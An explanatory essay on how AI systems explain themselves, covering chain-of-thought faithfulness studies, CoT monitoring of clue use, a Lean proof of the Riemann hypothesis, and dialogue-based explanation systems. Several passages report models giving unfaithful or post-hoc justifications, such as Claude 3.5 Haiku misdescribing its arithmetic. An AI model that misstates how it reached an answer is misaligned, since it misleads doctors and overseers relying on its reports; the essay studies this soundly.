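A medical explanation usually consists of findings that supposedly led to the diagnosis. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether such findings affected the answer. The researchers gave six models 150 questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set based on the American medical licensing exams. Each model had to reason step by step, list the key clinical concepts and choose one of five answers. The researchers then deleted the listed concepts from the question one at a time, asking again after each deletion. If the answer changed, they counted the deleted concept as a cause of the original answer. The score for a question is the share of cited concepts that pass this test, so a question where three of five pass scores 0.6.

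On average, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed. Individual models averaged from 13% (MiniMax-M2.5) to 33% (a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output). Correct answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 versus 0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They think a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible medical language.

The test can miss evidence that a model used. If the story of the man with the sore toe leaves out the wedding, a doctor will still diagnose gout from his age, his pill and the joint. By this measure the doctor didn't use the wedding, even if it made gout seem more likely. Typical cases often contain several clues to the same disease, and models probably get these cases right more often than others. That could produce much of the correctness paradox without any difference in faithfulness. Nobody has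 given doctors the same test, so we don't know what score an honest expert would get.

The test can also err in the other direction, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. When the researchers put the same question to OpenBioLLM-8B ten times, it gave the same answer only 73% of the time on average. If it varied as much during the deletion test, roughly a quarter of its answers would have changed with nothing deleted, which is close to its score of 28%. Chance can explain much less of MedGemma-27B's score of 23%, because that model was 96% consistent. Bolla and colleagues describe no control in which they asked again without deleting anything, or deleted a detail the model hadn't cited. In their worked example, two of the three concepts that passed were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Neither term appears in the case as printed, so it isn't clear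 what they deleted.

The study also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of cited concepts, and it warns against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The warning is sensible, but the 8.8% figure adds little support for it, because a single model answering the same question repeatedly shared only 3% to 13% of its concepts from one run to the next. Much of the mismatch between models may therefore come from variable wording or from the choice of which findings to list. The study does show that a list of key findings is poor evidence of what determined the answer, but its figure of 23.3% is too uncertain to estimate how often the models cited their real reasons.

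### Does the text need to mean anything?

Writing out steps often improves a model's answers, and there are two views of what this implies about the steps. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) caution against reading these steps, called a trace, as an account of where the answer came from. They cite three earlier papers as showing that traces can lead to correct answers even when they mean nothing to a reader. On this view, the text gives the model something to compute with, and its resemblance to an argument may be incidental.

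*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found models often continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. Other studies it reviews altered traces to see whether the answer changed, and their results suggested that larger models' traces in particular may not be faithful. In one such study, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude's reasoning short or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same after that, the missing or damaged steps probably weren't needed to produce it. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

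This evidence shows that a trace can be useful without being meaningful. Ordinary traces may still be meaningful, and the variation between tasks suggests that some of them affect the answer.

The main evidence for the opposing view comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR argues that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect them in the trace. METR therefore made hints that required work. One was a record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The model had to count the phrase's 54 characters and add them to get 4,056. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and METR kept only those that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a right answer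 very likely came from the hint.

METR also measured whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B could each work out a clue without writing any steps. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't, METR found only three traces that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor acknowledged the clue.

This standard is looser than the hint test's. For the clue "7 + 8 × 2", a trace passes if it attributes the multiplication to a dream and then correctly works out 23. The trace misstates where the sum came from, but a reader can still follow the calculation. By the stricter standard, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

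Even traces that failed the strict test were informative. OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and judged whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs with clues and 96.2% of those without. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a later replication of a different study, also found a difference between easy and hard hints. Across 11 models, unfaithful use was well above the baseline for simple hints but close to it for hints that required computation.

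The two views can be reconciled. A trace may contain the working when a model needs to write it out to reach an answer, but contribute little when the model already has the answer. In diagnosis, a model may recognise gout from the first line of a case, as an experienced doctor does, and then write a page of argument that contributed nothing to the answer. In an unusual case, it may need to write the argument to reach the diagnosis. Researchers could investigate this by first asking for the diagnosis alone, as METR did with its clues. If the model gives the same diagnosis without writing an argument, it probably didn't need one.

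## Is a complete proof a good explanation?

Many of the doubts about chains of thought would matter less if a system gave a proof that a computer could check step by step. Nobody would need to know how the system found its answer, because the proof would establish it. But the proof could still leave most of readers' questions unanswered.

Suppose a hospital's database of medical terms contains these four statements:

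1. Amputating a finger is an amputation located in a finger.
2. A finger is part of a hand.
3. Anything located in a part of the body is also located in the larger part that contains it.
4. An amputation located in a hand is an amputation of the hand.

A program derives from the four statements that amputating a finger is an amputation of the hand. Every step is valid. Statements 1 to 3 imply that the operation is in the hand, and statement 4 then implies that it is an amputation of the hand. A surgeon reading the proof will object to statement 4, because an operation in the hand may remove only a finger. The proof establishes its conclusion only if all four statements are true.

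This proof is also a decent explanation, because it is short enough for the surgeon to see which statement to reject. Other readers may want to know why a result holds, or which steps matter most. All of this can be very hard to find in a long proof.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions predicts about 78,630 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this kind of prediction never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted up to, which for a million is 1,000.

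On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a more general version, which he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Alpöge did not publish a readable paper with it because he considered the written version unfit to post. He said that version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called the figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

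The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on four grounds. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

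Nobody had to follow the argument to do any of this. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had published a list of such checks eight days before the release, as saying of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson bet on the first day that the proof would stand. But in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

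The mathematician Terence Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. The first, on the Euler equations for fluids, came with a proof that people could read. The second, on the related Navier–Stokes equations, had a paper whose general strategy was clear but which still needed proper writing up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. All three had Lean versions, so the ranking does not reflect how thoroughly a computer could check them.

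### Shorter and more readable versions

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in two much shorter editions. Others have tried to explain it in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the main parts of the argument.

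| Version | Length | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17 million lines | Yes |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, draft of 22 November | 265 pages | No, it rests on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| Map of the argument | 14 components | No, it refers readers to the Lean code |

Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so making a proof shorter doesn't necessarily make it easier to read.

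The guide and the map leave out most of the proof, but a mathematician can use them to see where to look. According to the map, the argument consists of one hard estimate about sums over primes and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. A reader who wants to know which steps matter learns more from that sentence than from any thousand lines of the code. Rubinstein's guide similarly derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, and it needs the 13 unproved hypotheses to establish that inequality.

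In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede call a proof logical if a mechanical procedure can check it, and intelligible if it gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of its ideas. They were writing in September about an AI proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, and argued that an answer without an intelligible proof isn't a real solution. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they apply a similar standard to Alpöge's result.

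The distinction is useful, but withholding the word "proof" is mostly a choice of definition. The Riemann hypothesis is proved, and a mathematician who needs it for another theorem can rely on it today. Mathematicians don't yet have the understanding they hoped would come with the proof.

An intelligible argument can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. The reports don't show that the problems are fatal, but nobody could rely on the draft as people could already rely on the Lean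 code.

Giving readers both kinds of proof doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two may not match. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came with a written proof and a Lean proof. They found that the two didn't correspond, so the successful Lean check didn't show that the written argument was correct. Wick and Thompson's reconstructed explanations carried the same risk. A readable guide to the Riemann proof will need to be linked to the code or checked separately.

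### How to display a proof

In sequent calculus, a common notation for formal proofs, each line lists the assumptions in force and the conclusions they support, so a proof repeats a lot of text. Libal, Riener and Rukhaia (2014), in *Advanced Proof Viewing in ProofTool*, write that the volume of data soon makes proofs of even simple arguments impossible to understand. They propose adding a second view, with the final step at the centre and earlier steps as arcs in rings around it, so that a reader can see the structure of the proof before dealing with the formulas.

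Other researchers have worked on proofs from databases like the hospital's, which computer scientists call ontologies. Such databases often use description logics, formal languages for stating how categories relate. *Evonne* (2022) presents a program that draws these proofs as trees or as vertical lists, which leave more room for long statements. In the tree, users can hide the part of the proof beneath any statement. In some proofs, they can also click on a step to see the rule it uses. Before the program generates a proof, users can tell it which terms they already know.

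*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) describes interviews with ten people who often worked with description logics. They compared proofs generated by different methods and reported which were easier to understand. They preferred a proof optimised for size to the standard version in one comparison, and a more detailed proof in another. For some other pairs, participants saw no difference, and most of them said both proofs had taken the same effort. The researchers concluded that the best method is often subjective, and kept all the methods in their software.

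Ten specialists' preferences are weak evidence about which display works best. People may also like a proof without understanding it any better, and readers who don't know the logic may need something quite different. But the two preferences do point to a real difficulty, because shortening a proof by using larger steps makes each step harder to follow. How large a step someone can follow depends on what they already know, so no single level of detail will suit every reader.

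### The case for dialogue

One response is to let readers ask about the parts they don't understand. Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982), in *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, studied transcripts of a radio show in which callers asked an expert for financial advice. They found that the conversations were best described as negotiations, with goals, strategies and moves on both sides. They argued that expert systems should therefore let users direct the dialogue, and should consider users' goals and expectations when interpreting and answering questions. Clancey later regretted leaving this kind of negotiation out of his account of explanation.

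The transcripts show how people get advice from a person, but they can't show whether the callers would have done worse with a good written answer, or whether people would negotiate with a program the same way.

In *Explanation and dialogue*, the sociologist Nigel Gilbert (1989) lists several faults of the proof traces that early expert systems printed. The traces followed the organisation of the program's knowledge, repeated any deduction that the program had used twice, and gave minute detail when users wanted an overview. A trace also covers only the case at hand. To learn something general from it, readers have to work out which details mattered, which requires already knowing a lot about the rules.

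Gilbert also points out that a trace is little help with questions about what the program didn't conclude. A doctor who reads a proof that the man with the sore toe has gout may want to know why the program rejected infection, but the trace contains only the rules that succeeded. Adding the rules that failed wouldn't be enough. A program can fail to reach a conclusion for an indefinite number of reasons, most of which would seem irrelevant to the doctor, so someone has to decide which ones to mention.

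A program that gives its explanation all at once has one chance to guess what the user needs, but in a dialogue it can recover from a wrong guess. Gilbert illustrates this with an abstract example that can be applied to the man with the toe. Suppose a program concludes that he has gout and mentions only that he takes a thiazide, assuming that the doctor knows how the drug affects the body but not that this patient takes it. In fact the doctor knows he takes it but not what it does. The doctor guesses the connection and replies, "Oh, so thiazides raise uric acid." The program can then infer which fact the doctor was missing. If the doctor couldn't guess the connection and asked "why?", the program could infer that it had assumed too much knowledge.

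Gilbert argues that the explanation in such an exchange emerges from the conversation rather than from either side alone, and that an observer might not be able to tell who was explaining to whom. The program can therefore start by assuming that the user knows everything necessary and wait to be asked, so it doesn't need an elaborate model of what each user knows. Gilbert acknowledges that the example is simple, because both sides reason the same way and know only a handful of facts. He adds that little was known about how people with conflicting beliefs come to understand each other.

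Another argument concerns what "why" means. The philosopher Daniel Rochowiak, writing in the late 1980s, considers the question "Why did part 234 fail?" In *Simple Explanations and Reasoning*, he gives three things the user might want to know:

- why the program concluded that the part had failed instead of asking for a test
- why this part failed and not part 123
- why the part failed instead of continuing to work

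A proof that part 234 failed answers only the first of these, and perhaps only in part. Rochowiak treats every suitable why-question as "why this rather than that?", and proposes that the program find out what the user has in mind before it answers. It would also check whether the question rests on a false assumption, such as that part 123 is still working. Two students built a preliminary prototype that included only some of these ideas.

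Miller (2019) drew a similar conclusion from a much wider body of social science. He described everyday explanations as contrastive, selected and social, meaning that they explain why one thing happened instead of another, pick out a few causes from many, and depend on who is listening. By these standards a complete proof is an odd explanation, because it doesn't contrast its conclusion with an alternative, leaves nothing out, and is the same for every reader.

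Mathematicians also learn from each other in conversation. In September 2026 Tao (2026) discussed another AI-assisted result, this one on fluid equations, whose authors had formalised their arguments in Lean. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, had explained some of the key ideas to him by phone, which Tao called a refreshing change from AI-based communication. In his post on the Riemann proof, Tao expected that having a human author to talk to would help with digesting it. But an author can explain only what he understands, and Alpöge was still learning parts of the argument himself. Mathematicians could also ask Claude, but they would have to check that its answers described the proof in the code.

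### The case for a fixed proof

Machines shouldn't necessarily explain things the way people explain them to each other. Friends and colleagues leave things out because they expect the listener to trust them. But when the listener has reason to doubt the source, leaving things out lets the explainer control what the listener sees. A complete proof takes away that control, so a surgeon can find statement 4 even if nobody expected it to cause trouble.

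A dialogue also depends on the user knowing what to ask. In MYCIN's consultation about J. Smith, the user who answered question 23 and forgot about the steroids would have had no reason to ask whether the program had considered them. Gilbert provides some evidence that this is a general problem, although he argues for dialogue. In studies, people rarely asked computers for explanations, even in experiments where a person was secretly playing the part of the computer. He suggests that users may not ask for help they don't expect to get, so they might ask for more help from a system with a better reputation.

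His account of why people ask for explanations is more worrying. He writes that people seem to want one only when something surprises them and they can't account for it themselves, except in special settings such as exams and court cases. A wrong answer that looks reasonable would therefore prompt few questions, and that is also when overreliance is most likely.

Another advantage of a fixed proof is that many people can examine the same text and combine their results. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the outcome of each check with its logs, and others could repeat the checks on their own machines because everyone had the same files. In dialogues, users ask different questions and get different answers, so one user's conversation may be of little use to another. Even the same question may get different answers, as Bolla and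 colleagues found when they compared the findings a model cited across runs.

Formal checking also has a good record so far. Aaronson noted in November 2026 that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn.

However, completeness is worth less if nobody reads the proof. The 17 million lines of Lean contain every step, but McBurnett observes that no human has read them through. That is acceptable in mathematics, because programs can do the checking and the starting assumptions are three axioms that mathematicians already accept. In medicine, doctors often disagree about the starting assumptions. A checker would accept the proof about the finger, and it would also accept a valid derivation from MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, whatever the child's condition. Someone with medical knowledge has to read the premises, so there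 must be few enough to read.

Most answers from language models don't come with such a proof. A chain of thought is a static explanation, because the model delivers it whole, but it may omit steps or contain invalid ones. It therefore has the drawbacks of a fixed text without the guarantee that makes a formal proof valuable.

### Choosing by purpose

Someone who only needs to know that a result is correct should want the fixed proof, and doesn't have to understand it. The same goes for anyone who plans to build on the result, unless they also need its methods. A hospital investigating a death also needs a fixed record, because it has to establish what the program did at the time, and the family, the doctors and the manufacturer must all be able to examine the same document. An explanation the program composes during the inquiry is a poor substitute.

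A student who wants to know why a result holds will usually do better with dialogue than with a complete proof, because a teacher or program can find out what the student already knows. The same is true of a doctor with one specific doubt, such as why the program favoured gout over infection. The doctor may not have time to read a full proof, and it might not contain the answer.

It is harder to say which kind of explanation suits a reader who is looking for mistakes. A reader who already suspects a mistake can ask about it directly. To find one they don't suspect, they need to see material they wouldn't have asked for, but no more than they can get through. A proof with collapsible parts, as in *Evonne*, partly meets this need because the whole argument stays available while the reader decides how much to open. The reader can still leave the faulty part closed, so a designer might keep the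 premises always visible and let people ask about everything else.

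## How can a system answer questions about its own reasoning?

A program that answers questions about its reasoning has to work out what the user means, which is hard when the whole question is "why?" or "huh?". Its answers also have to describe the reasoning that led to its conclusion. Expert systems kept good records of their reasoning but were clumsy in conversation. Language models converse easily, but their answers are not guaranteed to match how they reached a conclusion.

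### Remembering what an explanation was for

MYCIN answered every WHY question by moving up to the next goal, whatever the user meant. In 1989, Moore and Swartout described a planner that recorded its own explanations so that it could interpret a follow-up question using what it had just told the user.

The idea came partly from watching people give advice. Moore and Paris's *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues* includes a conversation in which a teacher says that the programming language C is "call-by-value" and gives a general definition, that a procedure works on a copy of the value it receives. The student still asks what call-by-value is, so the teacher gives an example in which a procedure adds 1 to its copy of a variable while the original stays at 3. To do the same, a program needs a record of the definition it tried and what that definition was for. If it has recorded only the purpose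 of the whole answer, it can start again with a different approach, but it can't repair the part that failed.

The planner starts from a goal, such as getting the user to understand a term or accept a recommendation. It searches a library for a strategy that achieves the goal, uses the strategy to split the goal into smaller ones, and continues until it reaches single statements. It saves the result as a text plan, which records the purpose of each part of the explanation, the planner's assumptions about the user and the other strategies it could have used.

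The content comes from a different record, the design history. The planner was part of the Explainable Expert Systems project. As in XPLAIN, a program-writer built each advisor and recorded its own decisions, which this project stored in the design history.

In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, Paris describes an exchange with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to Lisp programs. The user wants a program that is easier to maintain, and the advisor recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Both commands can store a value under a simple name such as *x*, but only SETF can store one inside a larger structure.

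When the user asks why the advisor recommends replacing SETQ with SETF, the planner takes on the goal of persuading the user. One strategy is to connect the recommendation to something the user already wants. The design history lists six goals that the replacement serves, from applying this change up to improving the program in general. The user is known to share two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain. The planner picks the more specific one, and the advisor replies that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain and that the replacement does this.

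The user asks why again. This could mean at least three things:

- why replacing SETQ with SETF makes a program easier to maintain
- why the advisor is using changes of this kind to do it
- why the advisor wants the program to be easier to maintain

MYCIN would have chosen the last meaning. The planner checks its text plan and takes the question to be about the most recent statement, which concerned SETQ and SETF. The advisor answers that changes that help maintenance are defined as those that replace a command with a more general one, and that SETF can store a value in any "generalized variable".

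This answer describes a step the program-writer took. The program-writer had no method for applying "changes that help maintenance", so it used the definition to turn that goal into one about more general commands, and recorded the substitution.

The user then asks what a generalized variable is, gets an abstract definition, and replies "Huh?" The reply doesn't identify what confused the user, but the text plan shows that the last explanation was a definition. The planner therefore switches to examples, and the advisor offers the two halves of a Lisp pair.

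Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, argue that a planner like this can work without a detailed, correct model of each user. If the program knows that a user hasn't met a term, it can define the term at once. Otherwise it can make an assumption, mark it as one, and reconsider it if the user objects. Users still had to phrase their questions in a restricted form of English.

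Paris writes that the explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate" because the system generates them from the knowledge it works with. That is a fair claim about their content, but it doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is right. The answer to the second "why?" ends at a definition, and nothing in the facts Paris lists explains why a more general command should make a program easier to maintain. Paris acknowledges that some readers may disagree that it does. A user who disagrees can still find the disputed statement by asking two questions, much as a surgeon can find the bad premise in the proof about the amputated finger.

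### Finding a missing fact

The advisor's users mostly wanted to understand a recommendation. In *Dialogue Explanations for Rule-Based AI Systems*, Xu, Collenette and colleagues (2023) deal with users who think the program is wrong. They assume that the user and the program each have some facts and rules, and that both reason correctly from them. If the user and the program reach different conclusions, they must differ in a fact or a rule, and the dialogue is meant to find it.

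Their example uses two rules about Covid-19, which both sides accept:

1. A vaccinated person without symptoms may meet friends.
2. A person who has lost their sense of taste and smell has symptoms.

The user and the program also both know that Jack is vaccinated. Suppose that only the user knows he still has his taste and smell. The program treats anything it can't prove as false, a convention called negation as failure. It can't prove that Jack has taste and smell, so it concludes that he has lost them, that he therefore has symptoms, and that he may not meet friends.

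A proof tree is little help when a program can't prove a conclusion. The tree for "Jack may meet friends" is a single node marked "unprovable", which doesn't show what is missing. Gilbert had pointed out that a program can fail to reach a conclusion for an indefinite number of reasons. Xu and colleagues avoid choosing among them by having the program ask about the user's reasoning.

Each side can ask "why?" or "why not?" To answer "why?", the side answering goes back one step in the proof tree and either says that the claim was an initial fact or names the rule that produced it. The only reply to "why not?" is to ask why the other side believes the claim. Neither side may ask the same question twice. Each keeps a list of what it has established about the other's facts, rules, beliefs and disbeliefs.

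Applied to Jack, these rules give the following sequence:

| Move | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| 1. The user asks why Jack may not meet friends | The user thinks he may |
| 2. The program asks why the user thinks so | The program can't prove it |
| 3. The user cites rule 1 | The user believes that Jack is vaccinated and doesn't believe that he has symptoms |
| 4. The program asks why the user doesn't believe that Jack has symptoms | The program has concluded that he does |
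| 5. The user asks why | The user can't derive any symptoms |
| 6. The program cites rule 2 | The program can't prove that Jack has taste and smell |
| 7. The user states that their facts differ | Jack's taste and smell is a fact for the user and missing from the program |

The user and the program stop discussing vaccination after the third move because they agree about it. They pursue only the claims they dispute, from meeting friends to symptoms to taste and smell. At the seventh move, the user could also have asked why the program doesn't believe that Jack has taste and smell, which would have led to the same fact a little later.

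The same method can find a missing rule. In *Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems*, a shorter paper by the same researchers, a program advises Sarah to self-isolate because it infers that she hasn't taken a Covid-19 test. The program lacks the user's rule that anyone with a negative PCR result has taken a test.

Xu and colleagues prove that these dialogues always end if the two sides have finitely many proof trees, each of finite size. Such trees contain a limited number of claims, a player can ask "why?" about each claim only once, and the number of other moves depends on the number of those questions. They also prove that there is always another legal move until someone has named a difference. Together, these results mean that every such dialogue ends with someone naming a real difference in facts or rules.

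The proofs also require each side's reasoning to be complete, meaning that for every claim it rejects, it has checked whether the conditions hold for each rule that could have established the claim. The working program, a Covid advice system, does not start with all of this reasoning and builds further proof trees as needed during the dialogue.

The guarantee is that the dialogue will find one difference between the two sides, but there may be others. The dialogue also doesn't settle who is right. If Jack had in fact lost his sense of smell and the user was mistaken, it would end at the same place. It also doesn't explore what would happen if the program accepted the missing fact, which Xu and colleagues leave for future work.

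The program's answers are faithful because the dialogue lets it cite a rule only if that rule appears in one of its proof trees. There is no such check on the user, who may reason badly or misremember a fact. The implementation offers a menu of legal replies. 24 volunteers compared it with printed proof trees.

### Running the question on the model

Many programs that make predictions contain no rules to cite. A model that predicts diabetes may combine blood glucose, age, body mass index and other measurements in hundreds of small calculations that mean nothing to a doctor. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers about the tools they used to explain such models. Twenty-four of the 26 were unhappy that they couldn't follow up on an explanation, and the same number disliked not knowing how accurate it was.

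The system that followed, TalkToModel, answers a question by turning it into operations and running them. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, give an example in which the user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their BMI were 10 points higher. The system proceeds in three steps:

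1. A language model translates the question into a small formal language. Here it needs one operation to select patients over 30, another to raise their BMI by 10, and a third to get predictions before and after the change.
2. The system runs these operations on the data and the diabetes model.
3. It puts the results into fixed sentence templates.

The system answers that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients, and for 69.9% with the higher BMI. If the user then asks which features matter most "for these people", another operation retrieves the group from earlier in the conversation. The language model can't make up an operation, because the system restricts its output to valid expressions in the formal language.

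The two percentages come from running the diabetes model on both versions of the data, so they describe the model's behavior rather than the patients' health. A doctor could not conclude from them that gaining weight would give another 17% of the patients diabetes.

Questions about why the model made a prediction are harder, because no single run answers them. TalkToModel uses methods that estimate how much each feature contributed, and different methods can give different rankings. It tests five candidates, four versions of a method called LIME and one of another called SHAP, and usually keeps the one that scores best on a test of faithfulness. The test adds random noise to the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

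Fudge = (1/*N*) × Σ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + noise)|

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability the model predicts for patient *x*, and the sum runs over *N* = 10,000 random disturbances. The system calculates this for the top-ranked feature, then for the top two together, and so on up to half of the features, and adds up the results. If a method has found the features that matter, disturbing them should change the prediction a lot.

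Suppose a model has four features, so that the test covers the top two, and two methods rank them differently:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature | Glucose | Age |
| Average change when only this feature varies | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Second feature | BMI | Glucose |
| Average change when both vary | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Score | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The system would use method A. If two scores are within 0.01 of each other, it prefers the method whose rankings are more stable.

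This is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but the best of five may still be poor. The score also measures only how sensitive the prediction is to small changes around one patient, so the resulting ranking doesn't describe the steps in the calculation. The answers in the published conversation don't include the score, although 24 of the 26 people interviewed had wanted a dialogue system to describe how accurate its explanations were.

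The translation in the first step can also go wrong. The best language model Slack and colleagues tried produced exactly the right operations for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes, 66.4% about reoffending and 63.5% about credit. For questions that needed a combination of operations it hadn't seen in training, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. These tests used T5, a small model by today's standards, and current models would probably do better. After a bad translation, the user gets a correct answer to a different question. The templates offer some protection because they repeat the group and the change, so a user who asked about women over 30 can see that the answer covers everyone over 30.

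### When a language model answers freely

Most people now question AI systems simply by typing another message to a chatbot. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) describes conversation as becoming the main way many users encounter AI, and so the main way these systems explain themselves. A language model can handle "huh?" without a library of strategies because it has the earlier conversation as input and has learned from a great deal of human dialogue what usually helps. It therefore does easily what Moore and Swartout's planner needed a text plan to do, but it has no equivalent of the design history.

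Suppose a model has diagnosed gout in the man with the sore toe, and a doctor asks why it ruled out infection. The model writes a reply that fits the conversation so far. It can give plenty of sensible reasons against infection, such as that nobody mentioned a fever or a cut. The doctor concludes that the model weighed the two diseases before choosing gout, but it may have weighed them for the first time while writing the reply.

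Xu and colleagues' program can't make this mistake, because it may only cite rules in its proof trees. A language model has no such restriction. If someone changed the model's earlier answer in the conversation to "infection" and then asked it why, it might well defend infection just as fluently. However, the model processes the earlier text again when it replies, so it may repeat some of the calculations that led to the original diagnosis. It may then give its real reasons, but the doctor can't tell from the reply whether it has.

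Claude 3.5 Haiku constructed a justification after the fact when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did the same when they explained their choice of stockings.

Keeping the model's chain of thought in the conversation helps somewhat, because the model can quote what it wrote before its answer and a reader can check the quotation. But the model's explanation is only as good as the chain of thought, which may have left out whatever determined the answer.

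A new justification can still be useful. Wick argued that trying to justify a conclusion independently may expose an error. For example, a model that searches for reasons against infection may find none. The doctor should treat the reply as a second opinion from the same source, not as an account of how the model reached its first conclusion.

### Giving the model something to report

Developers can restrict what a language model bases its answers on, for example by requiring evidence. DeepRare, the 2025 system for rare diseases, links its reasoning to medical sources that a doctor can open. This makes individual claims easier to check, but a model can produce a diagnosis first and then find a paper to support it, so a citation doesn't show what led to the diagnosis.

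*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2025) proposes a formal protocol in which a separate program decides which arguments a system may rely on. The program looks for a set of arguments that don't conflict with each other and that together answer every objection to any of them. Suppose the man with the sore toe also has a fever and a cut on his foot. His age, his pill and the painful joint support the argument that he has gout, but the fever and the cut support the objection that the joint is infected. If a test of the joint fluid finds crystals and no bacteria, this answers the objection, so the system may offer the diagnosis together with the test result. Without the test, the objection stands and the system can't present gout as justified.

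Castagna and colleagues prove that when the explainer answers questions successfully, its answers correspond to a set of this kind. They suggest combining the protocol with language models. The protocol would make a model's answers defensible given the available arguments, but the model might still have reached its diagnosis another way. This approach is close to Wick and Thompson's separate line of explanation, with stricter standards for the argument.

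In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) base the answers on computed results instead. They kept the explanation methods behind TalkToModel but replaced its translator and templates with a language model that can call 11 functions. These include getting a prediction, explaining it, explaining why the prediction wasn't something else, and testing a change to the input. The language model chooses a function, fills in the details from the conversation or asks the user for them, runs it, and puts the result into words.

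This makes the conversation more flexible, but the language model may misreport the result, a risk that TalkToModel's templates had removed. Nguyen and colleagues checked this with 71 questions from artificial conversations about two predictive models. The replies were faithful to the function's output 93.6% of the time for a model that classifies the sentiment of text, and 91.5% for one that predicts heart rate. In the conversations these questions came from, the language model had chosen the right function 92.5% and 96% of the time, respectively. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 13% of answers would contain at least one.

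Nguyen and colleagues also stress that their test covers only whether the reply matches the function's output. If the function explains the predictive model poorly, the language model can report the output perfectly and still mislead the user.

The procedure has a further weakness in its first step, where the language model decides whether it needs a function. If it doesn't call one, it answers from its training, with no computed result to support the answer. A user might not notice the difference unless the interface marks such answers, which would be easy because the system can detect whether it called a function.

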